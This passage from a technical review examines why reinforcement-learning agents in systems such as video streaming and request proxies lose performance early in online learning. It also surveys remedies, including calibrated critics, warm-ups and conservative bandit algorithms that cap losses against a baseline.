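Hamadanian and colleagues also tested an agent that controls simulated video streaming. The server sends video in four-second pieces, and the agent picks one of six quality levels for each piece. The viewer's player stores pieces that arrive early, and the picture freezes if it runs out of stored pieces. The reward rises with picture quality and falls with freezes and sudden changes in quality.

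The harm from an action can also be delayed here. Suppose the player has 12 seconds of video stored and the agent chooses a piece that takes 10 seconds to download. The viewer sees a sharp picture and no problem, but the stored video has shrunk to 6 seconds. If the next piece also takes 10 seconds to download, the picture freezes for 4 seconds.

Early in training on a difficult set of simulated connections, the unprotected agent caused freezes that added up to about the length of the video. By the end of training, freezes totalled only a few seconds, less than under the standard rule that bases quality on the amount of stored video. One reason the agent recovered is probably that each session starts afresh, so one viewer running out of stored video doesn't affect the next viewer, whereas a load balancer's queue affects everyone who arrives later.

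The safeguard in this case let the agent choose only when plenty of video was buffered and left other decisions to the standard rule. The researchers gradually lowered the required buffer until the agent had full control.

This protection created a new problem, because the agent got no practice with a nearly empty store. The researchers solved it by giving the agent a false reading each time it took control. They told it that the store held a random amount between zero and the true level, and calculated later readings from that amount. The agent could then make mistakes with an imaginary empty store while the viewer still had a full one. It avoided the severe early freezes, and its final performance didn't suffer.

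The method works because simple arithmetic describes how the store fills and drains. Inventing realistic readings for an overloaded group of servers would be much harder, because delays there depend on many requests at once.

### Why the early phase comes back

An agent may have almost stopped trying alternatives by the time the workload changes, so it has to explore again. In the request proxy, agents that explored only during their first workload did badly on later ones. Constant low-level exploration also produced poor policies and was hard to tune. The agents needed a new period of exploration for each new workload, and tail latency got worse each time before it improved.

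The agent needed 728,000 half-second decisions, or a little over four days of simulated traffic, to learn one workload. Learning three workloads would take more than twelve days, even if the agent never had to relearn any of them.

An agent trained without any exploration on live traffic can also perform poorly. In *How Reinforcement Learning Systems Fail and What to do About It*, a shorter account of the proxy experiments, Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues report that a pretrained agent's tail latency was 188% higher on one workload and 38% higher on another than that of policies trained for each workload in advance.

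Forgetting makes the problem worse. The proxy received workload B, then C, then A, then B again, and the agent went through another early drop in performance when B returned.

Hamadanian and colleagues dealt with this by adding an environment detector and training a separate policy for each kind of workload. The detector groups traffic by how often requests arrive and how large they are. It restores the matching policy when it recognises a known kind of workload, and starts a new policy and a new period of exploration when it finds a new kind.

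A 10% error rate in the detector did no visible harm. Separate policies performed much better than a single policy when each workload lasted about four days. When workloads changed about every six minutes, a single policy did equally well if the agent could see the features that distinguish the workloads, because its training data then contained a mixture of all of them.

The researchers also ran the system on logs with their natural changes left in. On a workload that changed smoothly over the day, separate policies with the safeguard improved tail latency by 22% on average over a single policy with the safeguard. A general-purpose change detector did poorly on the same logs. With its standard settings it started hundreds of models, so the researchers had to retune it. Their own detector worked because they knew which two features of the traffic mattered, and operators of other systems may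 not know this.

Splitting the work between policies also makes each one learn more slowly. If one kind of traffic occurs for eight hours a day, its policy needs twelve days to collect four days of experience.

Continuing to train on stored old data was less reliable. An agent with a small store forgot old workloads. With a large store, a new workload made up too little of the training data. Two mixed strategies each worked well on one schedule of workloads and less well on another.

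*Online Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Context-Driven Environments* (Hamadanian, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2023) later introduced a method that keeps a single policy. The method compares new conditions with stored examples of old ones. During each update, it limits how much the policy's choices may change in the old conditions. In a small maze where a trap appeared and later disappeared, an ordinary agent needed about 2,000 rounds of training to relearn the short route, while the new method recovered it almost at once.

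The results on the request proxy were less clear. Tail latency on one workload was 37–39% lower than with an ordinary agent trained in the same basic way, but that agent's results varied so much that the true gap is uncertain. There was no clear difference on the other workload. Every agent also had a grace period in which exploration carried no penalty, so the study's scores leave out the initial drop in performance.

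### Lasting overload on real traffic

Production systems sometimes stay overloaded after the original cause has gone, which engineers call a metastable failure. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with nearly the same arithmetic as the queue above. A system with a capacity of 1,000 requests a second receives 700. Interference cuts its capacity to 600, users' programs begin to retry, and the load doubles to 1,400. When the interference ends and capacity returns to 1,000, the retries still keep the system overloaded.

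One account attributes 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade to metastable failures. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), written by Amazon employees, describes such failures as rare and says that existing protections prevent or limit the vast majority of failures in the public cloud. Both can be true, since a rare type of failure can still cause a large share of the worst outages.

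These accounts are about ordinary software, not learning agents. They show that a temporary fault can leave a real service permanently overloaded, but not how often an agent's exploration would have that effect. The evidence that exploration can do this comes from simulations. Some of them use production logs, which make only the incoming traffic realistic. The Taobao Live trial involved real users, but its learner had a fallback rule throughout, so the trial can't show what would have happened without one.

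## Why pretraining softens the early drop but does not remove it

Untrained agents caused most of the damage described so far. One objection is that training an agent before it goes live should prevent this damage, because the agent will already have learned which actions are harmful.

Pretraining takes several forms. OnSlicing, a learning system for mobile networks, starts by imitating a rule-based policy, and chatbots that learn from their users start as language models trained on text. The most detailed measurements of the early drop come from offline-to-online learning, in which the agent trains first on recorded data and then on live interaction. In the experiments below, a simulator replaces the live system.

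Pretraining spares users the random first decisions of an untrained network. But many pretrained agents get worse when online learning begins, even if the task hasn't changed. The way agents learn from records explains much of this drop.

### Why learning from records requires pessimism

An agent of this kind usually has a critic as well as a policy. The critic estimates each action's value, which is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards.

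The critic learns by comparing each estimate with a target, which is the reward that followed the action plus the critic's own slightly discounted estimate for the next action. The gap between estimate and target is the temporal-difference error, and the critic is trained to reduce it.

The estimate for the next action is the least reliable part of the target. The current policy chooses that action, and the records may contain no example of it, so the estimate is partly a guess. The policy also tends to pick overestimated actions, as in the earlier example of 40 equally good actions. The agent can't correct the error from a fixed set of records, and the error spreads to the estimates for earlier actions because their targets include it.

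Designers deal with this in two main ways. Some penalise the policy for departing from the recorded actions, which is a form of imitation. Others make the critic pessimistic about actions the records don't cover. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a widely used pessimistic method, minimises this quantity:

α × (average estimate for the policy's actions − average estimate for the recorded actions) + ½ × (average squared temporal-difference error)

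The part in the first brackets lowers the estimates for actions the policy is likely to choose and raises them for actions in the records, with α setting the strength of this adjustment. If the policy is likely to choose only recorded actions, the two averages roughly cancel. Unfamiliar actions end up with low estimates, which keeps the policy close to what the records support.

### How the first live data upset the estimates

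Pessimistic value estimates protect an agent that can't test them, but they cause problems once the agent starts learning online. In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) pretrained agents with four methods on a simulated task in which a robot picks up an object and puts it down. All four started online learning at a score of around 0.5. Three improved slowly. The CQL agent got worse, then needed a lot of interaction to return to its starting score. It recovered while its value estimates, which had been far too low, rose to their true range.

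An invented example shows how low estimates can ruin a good policy. An agent's usual action is worth 80 points and an alternative is worth 50, but pessimistic training has produced estimates of 20 and 10. Both estimates are far too low, yet they are in the right order, so the agent still chooses the better action.

Online learning then proceeds like this:

1. The agent tries the alternative while exploring and gets a result worth 50.
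2. The critic raises its estimate for the alternative from 10 towards 50.
3. The alternative now scores higher than the usual action, which still has an estimate of 20.
4. The policy switches to the alternative, and performance in that situation falls from 80 to 50.

The drop lasts until new data raise the estimate for the usual action as well. The policy follows whichever estimate is highest at the moment, and the critic corrects its estimates unevenly across thousands of situations. If it corrected both actions' estimates at the same pace, the policy might never switch away from the usual action.

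Removing all pessimism isn't a safe fix, because the agent could go back to taking actions whose value it overestimates, which would cause a different kind of drop in performance.

Nakamoto and colleagues' remedy is to keep the critic pessimistic but stop its estimates from sinking too far. They call a critic calibrated if, in every recorded situation, its average estimate for the policy's actions is at least the true value of some reference policy. In practice, the reference is the policy that produced the records, because the recorded rewards show roughly what it earned. The change to CQL takes one line of code. Training stops pushing down the estimate for any of the policy's actions where it is already below the reference value.

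Suppose the recorded policy earned 60 in the situation above. Calibration raises the estimate for the usual action from 20 to at least 60, so the agent no longer switches when it discovers an alternative worth 50. It could still switch to an alternative worth 70 and lose 10 points. Calibration therefore protects against actions worse than the recorded policy, but not against every loss. If the records came from the baseline policy, this protection should keep the agent from falling far below the old system, but it can't guarantee that, because a neural network can't satisfy the calibration condition in every situation.

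The resulting method, Cal-QL, beat the best earlier methods on 9 of 11 benchmark tasks. During online learning, it keeps training on a mix of recorded and new data, which mattered a great deal.

### What happens when the agent discards its records

Retraining on a large old dataset is slow and expensive, and privacy or licensing rules may forbid keeping old data. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when an agent learns online from new data alone.

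On a simulated kitchen task, agents trained with CQL and with IQL, another common method, fell to a success rate of nearly 0% and never recovered. The Cal-QL agent fell and then recovered, but it struggled to improve beyond its pretrained level. Zhou and colleagues call an early drop with possible recovery "unlearning" and a collapse that makes recovery nearly impossible "forgetting". They argue that some unlearning may be unavoidable, because on certain tasks a tiny change in an action causes a huge change in reward.

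To find the cause, they varied the share of recorded data in each training batch from 25% to zero. As the share fell, the critic's error on the old records grew enormously, while its error on the new data stayed small. An operator who monitored only the error on live data would have missed the problem.

Zhou and colleagues also traced how underestimates spread to earlier actions. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step and each later step counts for 90% of the one before, so that a good action is worth 10 in total. The agent's first live steps lead to a situation the records didn't cover, where pessimistic training has left an estimate of 2. The target for the preceding action is then 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. Training lowers that action's estimate from the correct value of 10 towards 2.8, and the action before it gets a target of about 3.5. A method that stays pessimistic online makes this worse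 because it also keeps lowering estimates for everything missing from the small amount of new data. They call the process a "downward spiral". By the time the critic recovers, the policy has lost its pretrained behaviour.

Their remedy, Warm-Start RL (WSRL), begins with a warm-up in which the pretrained policy runs unchanged for 5,000 steps and the agent stores the results before any updates begin. The critic's first corrections can therefore draw on thousands of examples of the pretrained policy's behavior. WSRL then drops the pessimism and trains with an ordinary online method, using ten value networks to guard against overestimates. It learned faster than earlier methods, whether or not they kept the recorded data.

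A warm-up suits live traffic well because users get nothing worse than the pretrained policy during it. It delays learning only slightly, since 5,000 steps take about 42 minutes at two decisions a second, the rate in the request proxy described earlier.

Zhou and colleagues also found that Cal-QL improved more slowly than an agent with no pretraining that had the records in its memory from the start. The agent without pretraining therefore looks better when judged by final performance, but live users could tolerate it least, because an agent that starts with random weights behaves badly at first even if its memory is full of good examples.

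### How deep the drop is

Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, provide a formula for the depth of the drop, which they call stability:

stability = (lowest performance during online learning) − (the higher of the pretrained policy's performance and the records' average performance)

A score of zero means performance never fell below that reference level. Suppose the pretrained policy scores 0.8 and the records average 0.6. If performance falls to 0.5 and then climbs to 0.95, stability is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. Li and colleagues pair stability with plasticity, the gap between the best and worst performance, which here is 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45. Adding stability and plasticity to the reference level gives the best performance, 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.45 = 0.95.

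Plasticity can mislead because it counts recovery from a drop as improvement. An agent that fell to zero before reaching 0.95 would have a plasticity of 0.95, more than twice as high, for the same final result. Stability doesn't reflect how long a drop lasts, and the researchers measured performance only every 5,000 steps, so they could have missed shorter drops.

They combined 21 pairs of simulated task and dataset with three pretraining methods and ran each of the 63 resulting settings with ten random seeds. Their theory is that an agent should stay close to the pretrained policy or the records, whichever is better. They therefore expected methods that preserve the policy to do better in the 32 settings where it was clearly better, and methods that keep replaying the records to do better in the 23 where the records were. They expected no difference in the remaining 8.

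The theory predicted the correct result in 45 settings and the wrong winner in 3. In the other 15, it predicted a tie but one side won, or it predicted a winner but the sides tied. It was mostly right when there was a clear favourite, but right in only 2 of the 8 close cases. Widening the margin that counts as close from the researchers' 0.05 points to 0.1 reduces the number of correct predictions to 37.

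These predictions concern performance at the end of training, so they don't help an operator forecast the early drop. The measured drops are more useful for that. The table covers the 32 settings where the pretrained policy was better than the records, so an operator would consider deploying it. Scores run roughly from 0 to 1.

| Method during online learning | Average depth of drop, first 50,000 steps | Average gain over the starting level by 50,000 steps | Average gain by 500,000 steps |
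|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online updates | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Warm-up, then ordinary updates | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Recorded data mixed in | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Offline method continued | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Offline method continued and recorded data mixed in | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Network reset, recorded data mixed in | 0.62 | −0.03 | 0.40 |

The gains refer to the best policy found by that point. The starting scores average 0.62, so agents with ordinary updates had, on average, lost more than half their performance at their lowest point. The drops range from almost nothing to nearly all of an agent's performance, with a standard deviation about as large as the average drop.

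The last row shows how much pretraining helps. Resetting the network erases the pretraining, and performance falls almost to zero. Keeping the pretrained network cuts the drop from 0.62 to 0.35 even without further protection.

The methods with the shallowest drops also improved least. An agent that kept both its offline method and its records lost only about 12% of its starting performance, but by 500,000 steps it had gained 0.27, compared with 0.47 for the warm-up. An operator with a strict service-level agreement might accept that trade. The warm-up did little to make the drop shallower, but Li and colleagues tested it with one update per step instead of WSRL's four, so this result may not apply to the full method.

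In the 23 settings where the records were better than the pretrained policies, performance dropped by an average of 0.69 with ordinary updates. Most of that drop existed before online learning began, because the pretrained policies started an average of 0.53 below the records. An operator could avoid this part of the loss by comparing the pretrained agent with the old system before handing over any traffic.

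Li and colleagues also examined the critics, and their results support Zhou and colleagues' account. In a representative case where the recorded data was better than the pretrained policy, an agent that used only a warm-up saw its critic's squared error on old records pass 1,000 within the first 100,000 steps, and its value estimates diverged. Where the pretrained policy was better, the error peaked near 100 and the estimates did not diverge. Mixing recorded data into training kept the critic stable.

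### How long recovery takes

More recent methods still show the drop. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces HiP3, which pretrains a pool of policies ranging from cautious to optimistic. During online learning, a contextual bandit picks one of five policies for each situation, and the agent updates only the policy it used.

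Keeping a pool of policies helps because the right amount of caution depends on whether conditions have changed. The researchers pretrained cautious and optimistic policies on four datasets and gave each 100,000 steps of online learning. On unchanged tasks, the cautious policies averaged 86.2 and the optimistic ones 57.2, on a scale where 100 is expert level. When the researchers altered gravity, friction, noise and rewards, the cautious policies averaged 33.8 and the optimistic ones 68.2. The cautious policies' lower score under changed conditions is awkward for operators, since changing workloads are the main reason to learn online.

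HiP3's final scores were much better on average than those of earlier methods, but its performance still dropped at first. On four changed tasks, it fell by an average of 12.7 points from its starting level, compared with 13.4 for Cal-QL and 16.3 for a combination of two older methods. HiP3's lowest scores on these tasks averaged 26.3, so it lost roughly a third of its starting performance. On four unchanged tasks, it fell by 7.9 points, more than twice Cal-QL's 3.4. Comparing these drops is a little unfair to HiP3, because an agent that starts with a low score can lose fewer points.

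The researchers then timed HiP3's recovery in 24 runs, three on each of the eight tasks. The median recovery took 12,000 steps. Eighteen runs recovered within 20,000 steps, and all 24 did within 38,000. Recovery was faster for a simulated running robot than for a one-legged hopping robot. Depending on the task, the median was 7,000 to 11,000 steps for the running robot and 17,000 to 26,000 for the hopping robot.

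An operator should expect worse results than these figures suggest, for two reasons. First, a run counts as recovered at the first checkpoint where it returns to its starting level, even if it dips again later. Second, HiP3 chooses its five candidates by running every policy in its pool on the new task for up to 500 steps. With the 100 policies in these experiments, that could take 50,000 steps before the count begins, and on live traffic users would experience all of them. Ranking the policies without new interaction avoids these steps and lowered the final average on the four changed tasks only from 82.1 to 78.4.

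The researchers list the early drop among HiP3's limitations. For practical use, they suggest keeping the offline policy as a fallback or delaying aggressive updates.

### Self-imitation and lost capacity to adapt

Two other papers from 2026 look for causes in the policy instead of the critic. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that imitate recorded actions as part of their training. Imitation keeps the agent close to sensible behaviour as long as the records stay available, but if the agent discards them, the same training step makes it copy its own recent actions, including its mistakes.

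Their main tests used a policy that proposes several actions in each situation, and the critic picks the one with the highest estimate. As imitation continued, the proposals became more alike. The agent then visited fewer situations, so the critic received narrower data and gradually lost its ability to tell good situations from bad ones. The agent's error in reproducing the original recorded actions rose sharply within the first 100,000 steps.

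The fix is to freeze the part of the policy that proposes actions while the critic keeps learning which proposal is best. Across 35 simulated tasks and three algorithms, this did much better overall than continued imitation. Stopping imitation late helped less. On a task with two cubes, the final success rate was 85% when imitation stopped immediately, 71% when it stopped after 200,000 steps, and 40% when it never stopped.

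Islam and colleagues tested several alternative explanations:

- *The imitation was too strong or too weak.* Changing its weight from a tenth of the usual value to ten times that value didn't prevent the collapse.
- *The agent had too little new data at the start.* A warm-up of 25,000 steps kept performance from flattening near zero, but freezing still worked far better.
- *The optimiser's statistics were out of date.* The program that adjusts the network's weights keeps running averages from earlier training and uses them to set the size of each adjustment. Averages left over from pretraining might suit the new data badly. Clearing them when online learning began made no difference in any of six configurations, and success stayed at zero.

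Freezing doesn't always work. It failed with simpler policies that can only propose variations on a single action. Islam and colleagues also warn that a frozen policy may not cope with large changes in the environment.

In *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Qing and colleagues (2026) recommend almost the opposite of stopping the policy from changing. They argue that long training on fixed records leaves a policy network too rigid to learn much afterwards. As a sign of rigidity, they track the share of the network's units that respond to a typical input.

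On one maze task, agents pretrained for between 250,000 and 2 million steps all scored about the same at the end of pretraining, but longer pretraining left fewer active units and smaller gains online. The agents pretrained for 1 million or 2 million steps hardly improved online. This is a correlation over 20 random seeds, so the inactive units may be a symptom of the problem and not its cause.

The REFIT method trains a fresh network to copy the pretrained policy. Half of the new network's units stay frozen at their random starting values during the copying and become trainable when online learning begins. After 300,000 online steps, total scores were 35% higher than with plain IQL and 20% higher than with plain Cal-QL. On six tasks with IQL, the combined score was 362 without a fresh network or copying, 402 with a fresh network alone, 445 with copying added, and 472 with the temporary freezing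 as well.

### Where the explanations conflict

In the REFIT experiments, performance fell sharply at the start of online learning when the researchers copied the critic into a fresh network, but mostly held steady when they copied only the policy. Disturbing the value estimates was enough to cause a drop, which fits the accounts of Nakamoto et al. and Zhou et al. Rigidity better explains why an agent stops improving than why it suddenly gets worse.

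The two papers differ on whether to free the policy or freeze it, partly because their conditions differ. Islam and colleagues freeze a policy whose records are gone and rely on the critic for improvement. REFIT needs the records to make its copy, and the improvement must come from its policy. Neither paper directly compares the two remedies in an experiment, so an operator can't tell from these papers which would work better on a given system.

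The conflicting findings on warm-ups are harder to reconcile. Zhou and colleagues present a short warm-up as the step that prevents collapse. Li and colleagues found that it barely reduced the depth of the drop, and Islam and colleagues found that a warm-up five times as long helped only partly if imitation continued. A warm-up adds little overhead and is probably worth including, but these results don't justify relying on it alone.

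All of these measurements come from simulated robots that walk, solve mazes or handle objects. In such benchmarks, a robot that falls over starts its next attempt upright, so an agent can make mistakes for 12,000 steps without changing the task. Queues don't reset, and the load balancer in the earlier example could no longer prevent a collapse after about a minute of excessive copying, or roughly 125 half-second decisions. A pretrained agent that made the same mistake during its early drop could cause a collapse long before its performance recovered.

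## Limiting exploration by a budget

Pretraining usually makes the early drop smaller, but it doesn't limit how much users can lose. An operator can instead set a limit first and let the learner explore only while losses stay within it. Wu and colleagues worked out how to do this for Zonlex, a fictional company that can't lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point.

### A limit that applies at every moment

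Their conservative constraint is a single inequality:

reward earned in the first t rounds ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t, for every t

Here μ₀ is the baseline's average reward per round, and α is the share of that reward the operator is willing to lose, which is 0.1 for Zonlex. The left side adds up the true average reward of each option the learner chose, so a run of bad luck doesn't count as a breach.

The exploration budget is the left side minus the right side. In the earlier example of five page layouts, the baseline earns 0.5 points per visit, so the website must average at least 0.45. Each visit to the baseline adds 0.05 to the budget. A visit to a layout that earns 0.4 subtracts 0.05, and a visit to one that earns nothing subtracts 0.45.

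The words "for every t" make the constraint much stricter than a limit on the final total. Over 10,000 visits, the website must earn 4,500 points. If only the final total counted, the learner could earn nothing for the first 1,000 visits and then match the baseline for the other 9,000. It would finish with 4,500 points, but Zonlex would have run out of cash long before then. Under the conservative constraint, the learner has to build up points above the required minimum before it can risk losing some by exploring.

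### How Conservative UCB decides

The learner doesn't know the true averages, so it can't calculate its real budget. Conservative UCB uses a cautious estimate instead. In each round it takes four steps:

1. **Work out a range for each option.** For each alternative to the baseline, the range is the observed average plus or minus √(ψ/s), where s is the number of trials so far. In the simplest version, ψ is 2 ln(Ks³/δ), where K is the number of alternatives and δ is the accepted probability that any range ever misses the true average. The baseline's range is the single value μ₀, which the operator knows from long use.
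2. **Pick a candidate.** This is the option whose range has the highest upper end, as in ordinary UCB.
3. **Estimate the reward cautiously.** The algorithm credits μ₀ for every baseline round so far. For every trial of an alternative, it credits the lower end of that option's current range, or zero if the lower end is negative. It then adds the same cautious credit for the candidate.
4. **Check the budget.** The algorithm subtracts (1 − α)μ₀t from this estimate. If the result is zero or more, it plays the candidate. Otherwise, it plays the baseline.

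The constraint holds in every round as long as all the ranges contain the true averages, which has a probability of at least 1 − δ. In step 3, when an option's range narrows and its lower end rises, the algorithm also reduces the loss it assumes for all of that option's earlier trials, so the budget grows.

### The first trials

An untried layout gets a credit of zero, since it might earn nothing. The algorithm therefore begins like this:

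| Round | Baseline rounds so far | Reward credited if it tries an alternative | Reward required | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | Baseline |
| 9 | 8 | 4.0 | 4.05 | Baseline |
| 10 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 | Alternative |
| 11 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.95 | Baseline |
| 19 | 17 | 8.5 | 8.55 | Baseline |
| 20 | 18 | 9.0 | 9.0 | Alternative |

The agent needs nine baseline rounds before it can try the layout once. After that trial, the layout's range is still so wide that its lower end is below zero, so the agent needs another nine baseline rounds and the next trial comes in round 20. Exploration starts at a tenth of traffic because α is a tenth. The baseline's average doesn't affect this share, since the allowance gained in a baseline round and the allowance used by a trial are both proportional to it.

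Exploration speeds up once the lower ends rise above zero. The next table gives estimates of this speedup for δ = 1/10,000, assuming that the observed averages always equal the true ones. A real run would differ because of chance.

| Visits | Share that goes to alternatives |
|---|---|
| First 3,600 | 10% |
| 3,600 to 9,100 | 17% |
| 9,100 to 15,300 | 40% |
| After 15,300 | 100% |

After 3,600 visits, the website is less than 8 points behind the baseline, although the constraint permits a shortfall of 180. The algorithm limits exploration because the alternatives might earn nothing, but they actually earn at least 0.4. An operator who knew this from the start could count each trial as earning 0.4. Each trial would then use 0.05 of the budget, which a single baseline visit would restore, so exploration could begin at half of traffic.

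### Two simpler plans

A fixed test group of 10% of visitors starts at the same rate. It satisfies the constraint on average but not at every moment, because random assignment might put the first visitor in the test group. The larger difference is that the fixed group later stays at 10% however good the results are. Its test took 40,000 visits in the earlier calculation. Conservative UCB permanently stops using the baseline after about 15,300 visits, even though it requires stronger evidence.

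The other simple plan is to save first and explore later. Suppose Zonlex plans for five years and wants to be safe even if the alternatives earn nothing. It must use the baseline for the first four and a half years and can explore only in the last six months, which leaves little time to benefit from what it learns.

Wu and colleagues describe a better version called BudgetFirst, which saves only enough to cover the theoretical worst-case regret of ordinary UCB. If that regret is 500 points and the learner saves 0.05 per visit, it needs 10,000 visits before it can explore freely. BudgetFirst has to save for the worst case before it has any evidence, whereas Conservative UCB learns from early trials with little regret that it needs to save less.

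### What the limit costs

With high probability, the regret of Conservative UCB after n rounds is at most of the order of

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀)

K is the number of alternatives, and L is the value of ψ after n trials, which grows only with the logarithm of n. The first term is the regret of ordinary UCB, and the second is the regret added by the constraint. In the layout example, 1/(αμ₀) is 20, and tightening the limit from 10% to 1% raises it to 200. In BudgetFirst, this factor multiplies the main regret term, so the regret added by the constraint keeps growing with the square root of n.

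The price also depends on how good the baseline is. A more detailed version of the bound includes, for each alternative, the factor

Δ₀ / max(Δᵢ, Δ₀ − Δᵢ)

where Δ₀ is the gap between the baseline and the best option, and Δᵢ is the gap between the alternative and the best option. For a layout that earns 0.4 when the best earns 0.6, the factor is 0.5 if the baseline earns 0.5, but only 0.05 if the baseline earns 0.59. A nearly optimal baseline loses little while the learner saves, and the learner can soon discard clearly bad alternatives.

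No algorithm can avoid this kind of cost altogether. Wu and colleagues proved that any learner that keeps its expected total above the required share faces some set of averages for which its expected regret is at least the larger of

K/(51.5αμ₀) and √(Kn)/7.2

with the constants rounded. The proof uses only the total after the last round, so a weaker promise wouldn't lower this minimum. In the layout example, the first quantity is less than 2 points, which is trivial. If Zonlex could lose only 0.1% of its revenue, it would be about 155 points and would exceed the second quantity for roughly the first 310,000 visits. The theorem therefore matters most for operators with very tight limits.

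The paper's simulations use the same five averages as the layout example, with about 4,000 runs for each setting. Over 10,000 rounds, the regret of Conservative UCB rose as α approached zero. With α fixed at 0.1, its long-run average regret came close to that of ordinary UCB. Regret changed fairly little when the algorithm had to estimate the baseline's average. A rule by Lattimore that protects only the final total had very low regret, but it broke the constraint in the early rounds. So protecting users from the first round onward increases regret in practice, even though the theoretical minimum is the same for both guarantees.

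Protection reduces total reward more when rewards follow no fixed pattern. For that case, Wu and colleagues give a similar algorithm whose extra loss is of the order of KL²/(αμ₀)², so the factor of 20 in the example becomes 400. They don't know whether a better algorithm could avoid this increase.

### Options that suit different users

A website with varied visitors needs a different comparison, because the baseline may show different pages to different people. Kazerouni and colleagues extended the constraint to this setting. As in the contextual bandits described earlier, the expected reward is a weighted sum of descriptive numbers. Here each option has its own numbers, but all options share the same unknown weights, so the learner gains information about every option from each trial.

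Their algorithm keeps a set of plausible weights instead of a separate range for each option. It picks the option that looks best under the most favourable weights in the set. It then recalculates the total reward of all its past trials, plus the new one, under the least favourable weights. If the total still meets the constraint, it plays the option. Otherwise, it follows the baseline policy for that user.

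Kazerouni and colleagues proved that the algorithm falls back on the baseline only a limited number of times, however long it runs. The extra regret from caution therefore stops growing, whereas the bound of Wu and colleagues keeps growing slowly. But with four numbers describing each option, α = 0.1 and plausible values for the other quantities, the limit exceeds 60 million baseline rounds.

The algorithm did far better than that in simulation. Kazerouni and colleagues created 100 options, each described by four numbers, made the tenth-best option the baseline and averaged the results of 1,000 runs of 40,000 rounds. The algorithm followed the baseline at first, then approached the performance of the unconstrained version. It never broke the constraint, while the unconstrained version broke it in a significant share of the first 1,000 rounds, especially when α was small.

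### Less caution under the same limit

Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues found that these methods are more cautious than necessary (*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, 2020). They ran a version of Conservative UCB that checked the constraint using the true average rewards, and its regret was almost as low as that of ordinary UCB. Most of the added regret in their simulation therefore came from pessimistic estimates of the budget, not from the constraint itself.

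The learner has already received the rewards from past trials, so the first change is to add them up and subtract a margin for luck. This margin is usually smaller than the combined uncertainty about every option's average. The second change is that when the budget can't cover the candidate, the learner picks the most promising option the budget can cover instead of returning to the baseline.

They tested the changes on 70 random problems with ten options and α = 0.05, each lasting a million rounds. The new method cut regret by more than 51% on every problem. The first change alone cut regret by 43%, and the second alone by 12%.

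Another way to make the constraint less restrictive is to check it less often. A manager may look at revenue only every few days, so the learner could fall behind as long as it can catch up by the next check. Suppose the website checks after 1,000 visits. The learner may try an option now if using the baseline layout for the remaining visits would still bring the total to the required 450 points. It could therefore use all of its first 100 visits for untried layouts and make up the shortfall over the next 900.

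This is the same number of trials that the ordinary constraint would permit by visit 1,000, but the learner gets the results much sooner. The early drop is much deeper, since the first 100 visitors might all see a worthless page. In theory, the constraint causes no additional loss if the checks are far enough apart, but if they come without warning, the learner has to satisfy it at every step.

Garcelon and colleagues also used real ratings of 40 jokes by 19,181 people. In each run, the learner had to learn one new user's tastes with α = 0.01. The improved method had less than half the regret of the algorithm by Kazerouni and colleagues, and checking less often reduced regret further. But each run lasted 100,000 rounds, far more than the number of jokes a real person would rate.

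All the guarantees so far concern expected reward and can fail with a small probability. Du, Wang and Huang (2021), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, wanted a guarantee on the reward the learner actually receives, with no chance of failure. Their algorithm adds up the rewards received so far, assumes the next trial will return zero, and explores if the total still meets the requirement. This check needs no confidence ranges.

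In the example with μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the first trial again comes in round 10. If it returns 0.6, the learner has 5.1 points and needs only 4.95 by the end of round 11, so it can explore again in that round. Conservative UCB would wait until round 20. If the trial returns nothing, this learner also waits until round 20.

The certainty comes from two assumptions: no reward is below zero, and the baseline gives a known, constant reward, like interest on a bank deposit. Du and colleagues note that a random baseline reward within known limits would also work if the lower limit is above zero. A web page doesn't meet that condition, because a visitor may not click on it.

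### When actions change the system

Returning to the baseline always refills the budget in a bandit problem, but not always in a system whose state depends on earlier actions. In the earlier load-balancing example, the baseline would need eight minutes to clear the queue the learner left, and during that time it would earn less reward than if it had been running all along.

Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, considered four ways to define the constraint for such systems.

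- *Compare long-run averages.* Every policy has an average reward that it approaches if it runs for long enough. A learner that keeps switching policies may earn much less than these averages suggest.
- *Compare the rewards actually received.* This is impossible to guarantee. Even the best possible policy can have bad luck with demand or delays while the baseline would have had good luck. An allowance for luck would have to grow with the square root of time, so the permitted shortfall would keep growing too.
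- *Compare expected rewards over everything the learner might have done.* The operator sees only one run, so there is no reliable way to estimate this.
- *Compare expected rewards for the policies the learner actually chose.* The calculation takes the sequence of policies as given and averages over the luck in the system. The learner can estimate this from its data, so Garcelon and colleagues adopted it.

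Du and colleagues' guarantee for received rewards doesn't contradict this, because their baseline gives a known reward and no action affects later rounds.

The resulting algorithm, CUCRL2, keeps a set of plausible models of the system. At the start of each episode, it finds the policy that would do best under the most favourable model. It then estimates that policy's reward under the least favourable model and subtracts an allowance for starting in a bad state. If the budget covers the possible loss, the policy runs for the whole episode. An episode can be at most one step longer than the last, so the algorithm can bound the possible loss before the episode starts.

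The guarantee assumes that every policy can get from any state to any other in a finite average time, so it does not cover the collapses described earlier. Slow recovery weakens the guarantee, because the bound on the number of baseline steps grows with the square of the longest average time that any policy needs to get from one state to another. The bound also grows with the square root of the total number of steps, whereas in a bandit problem it is nearly constant.

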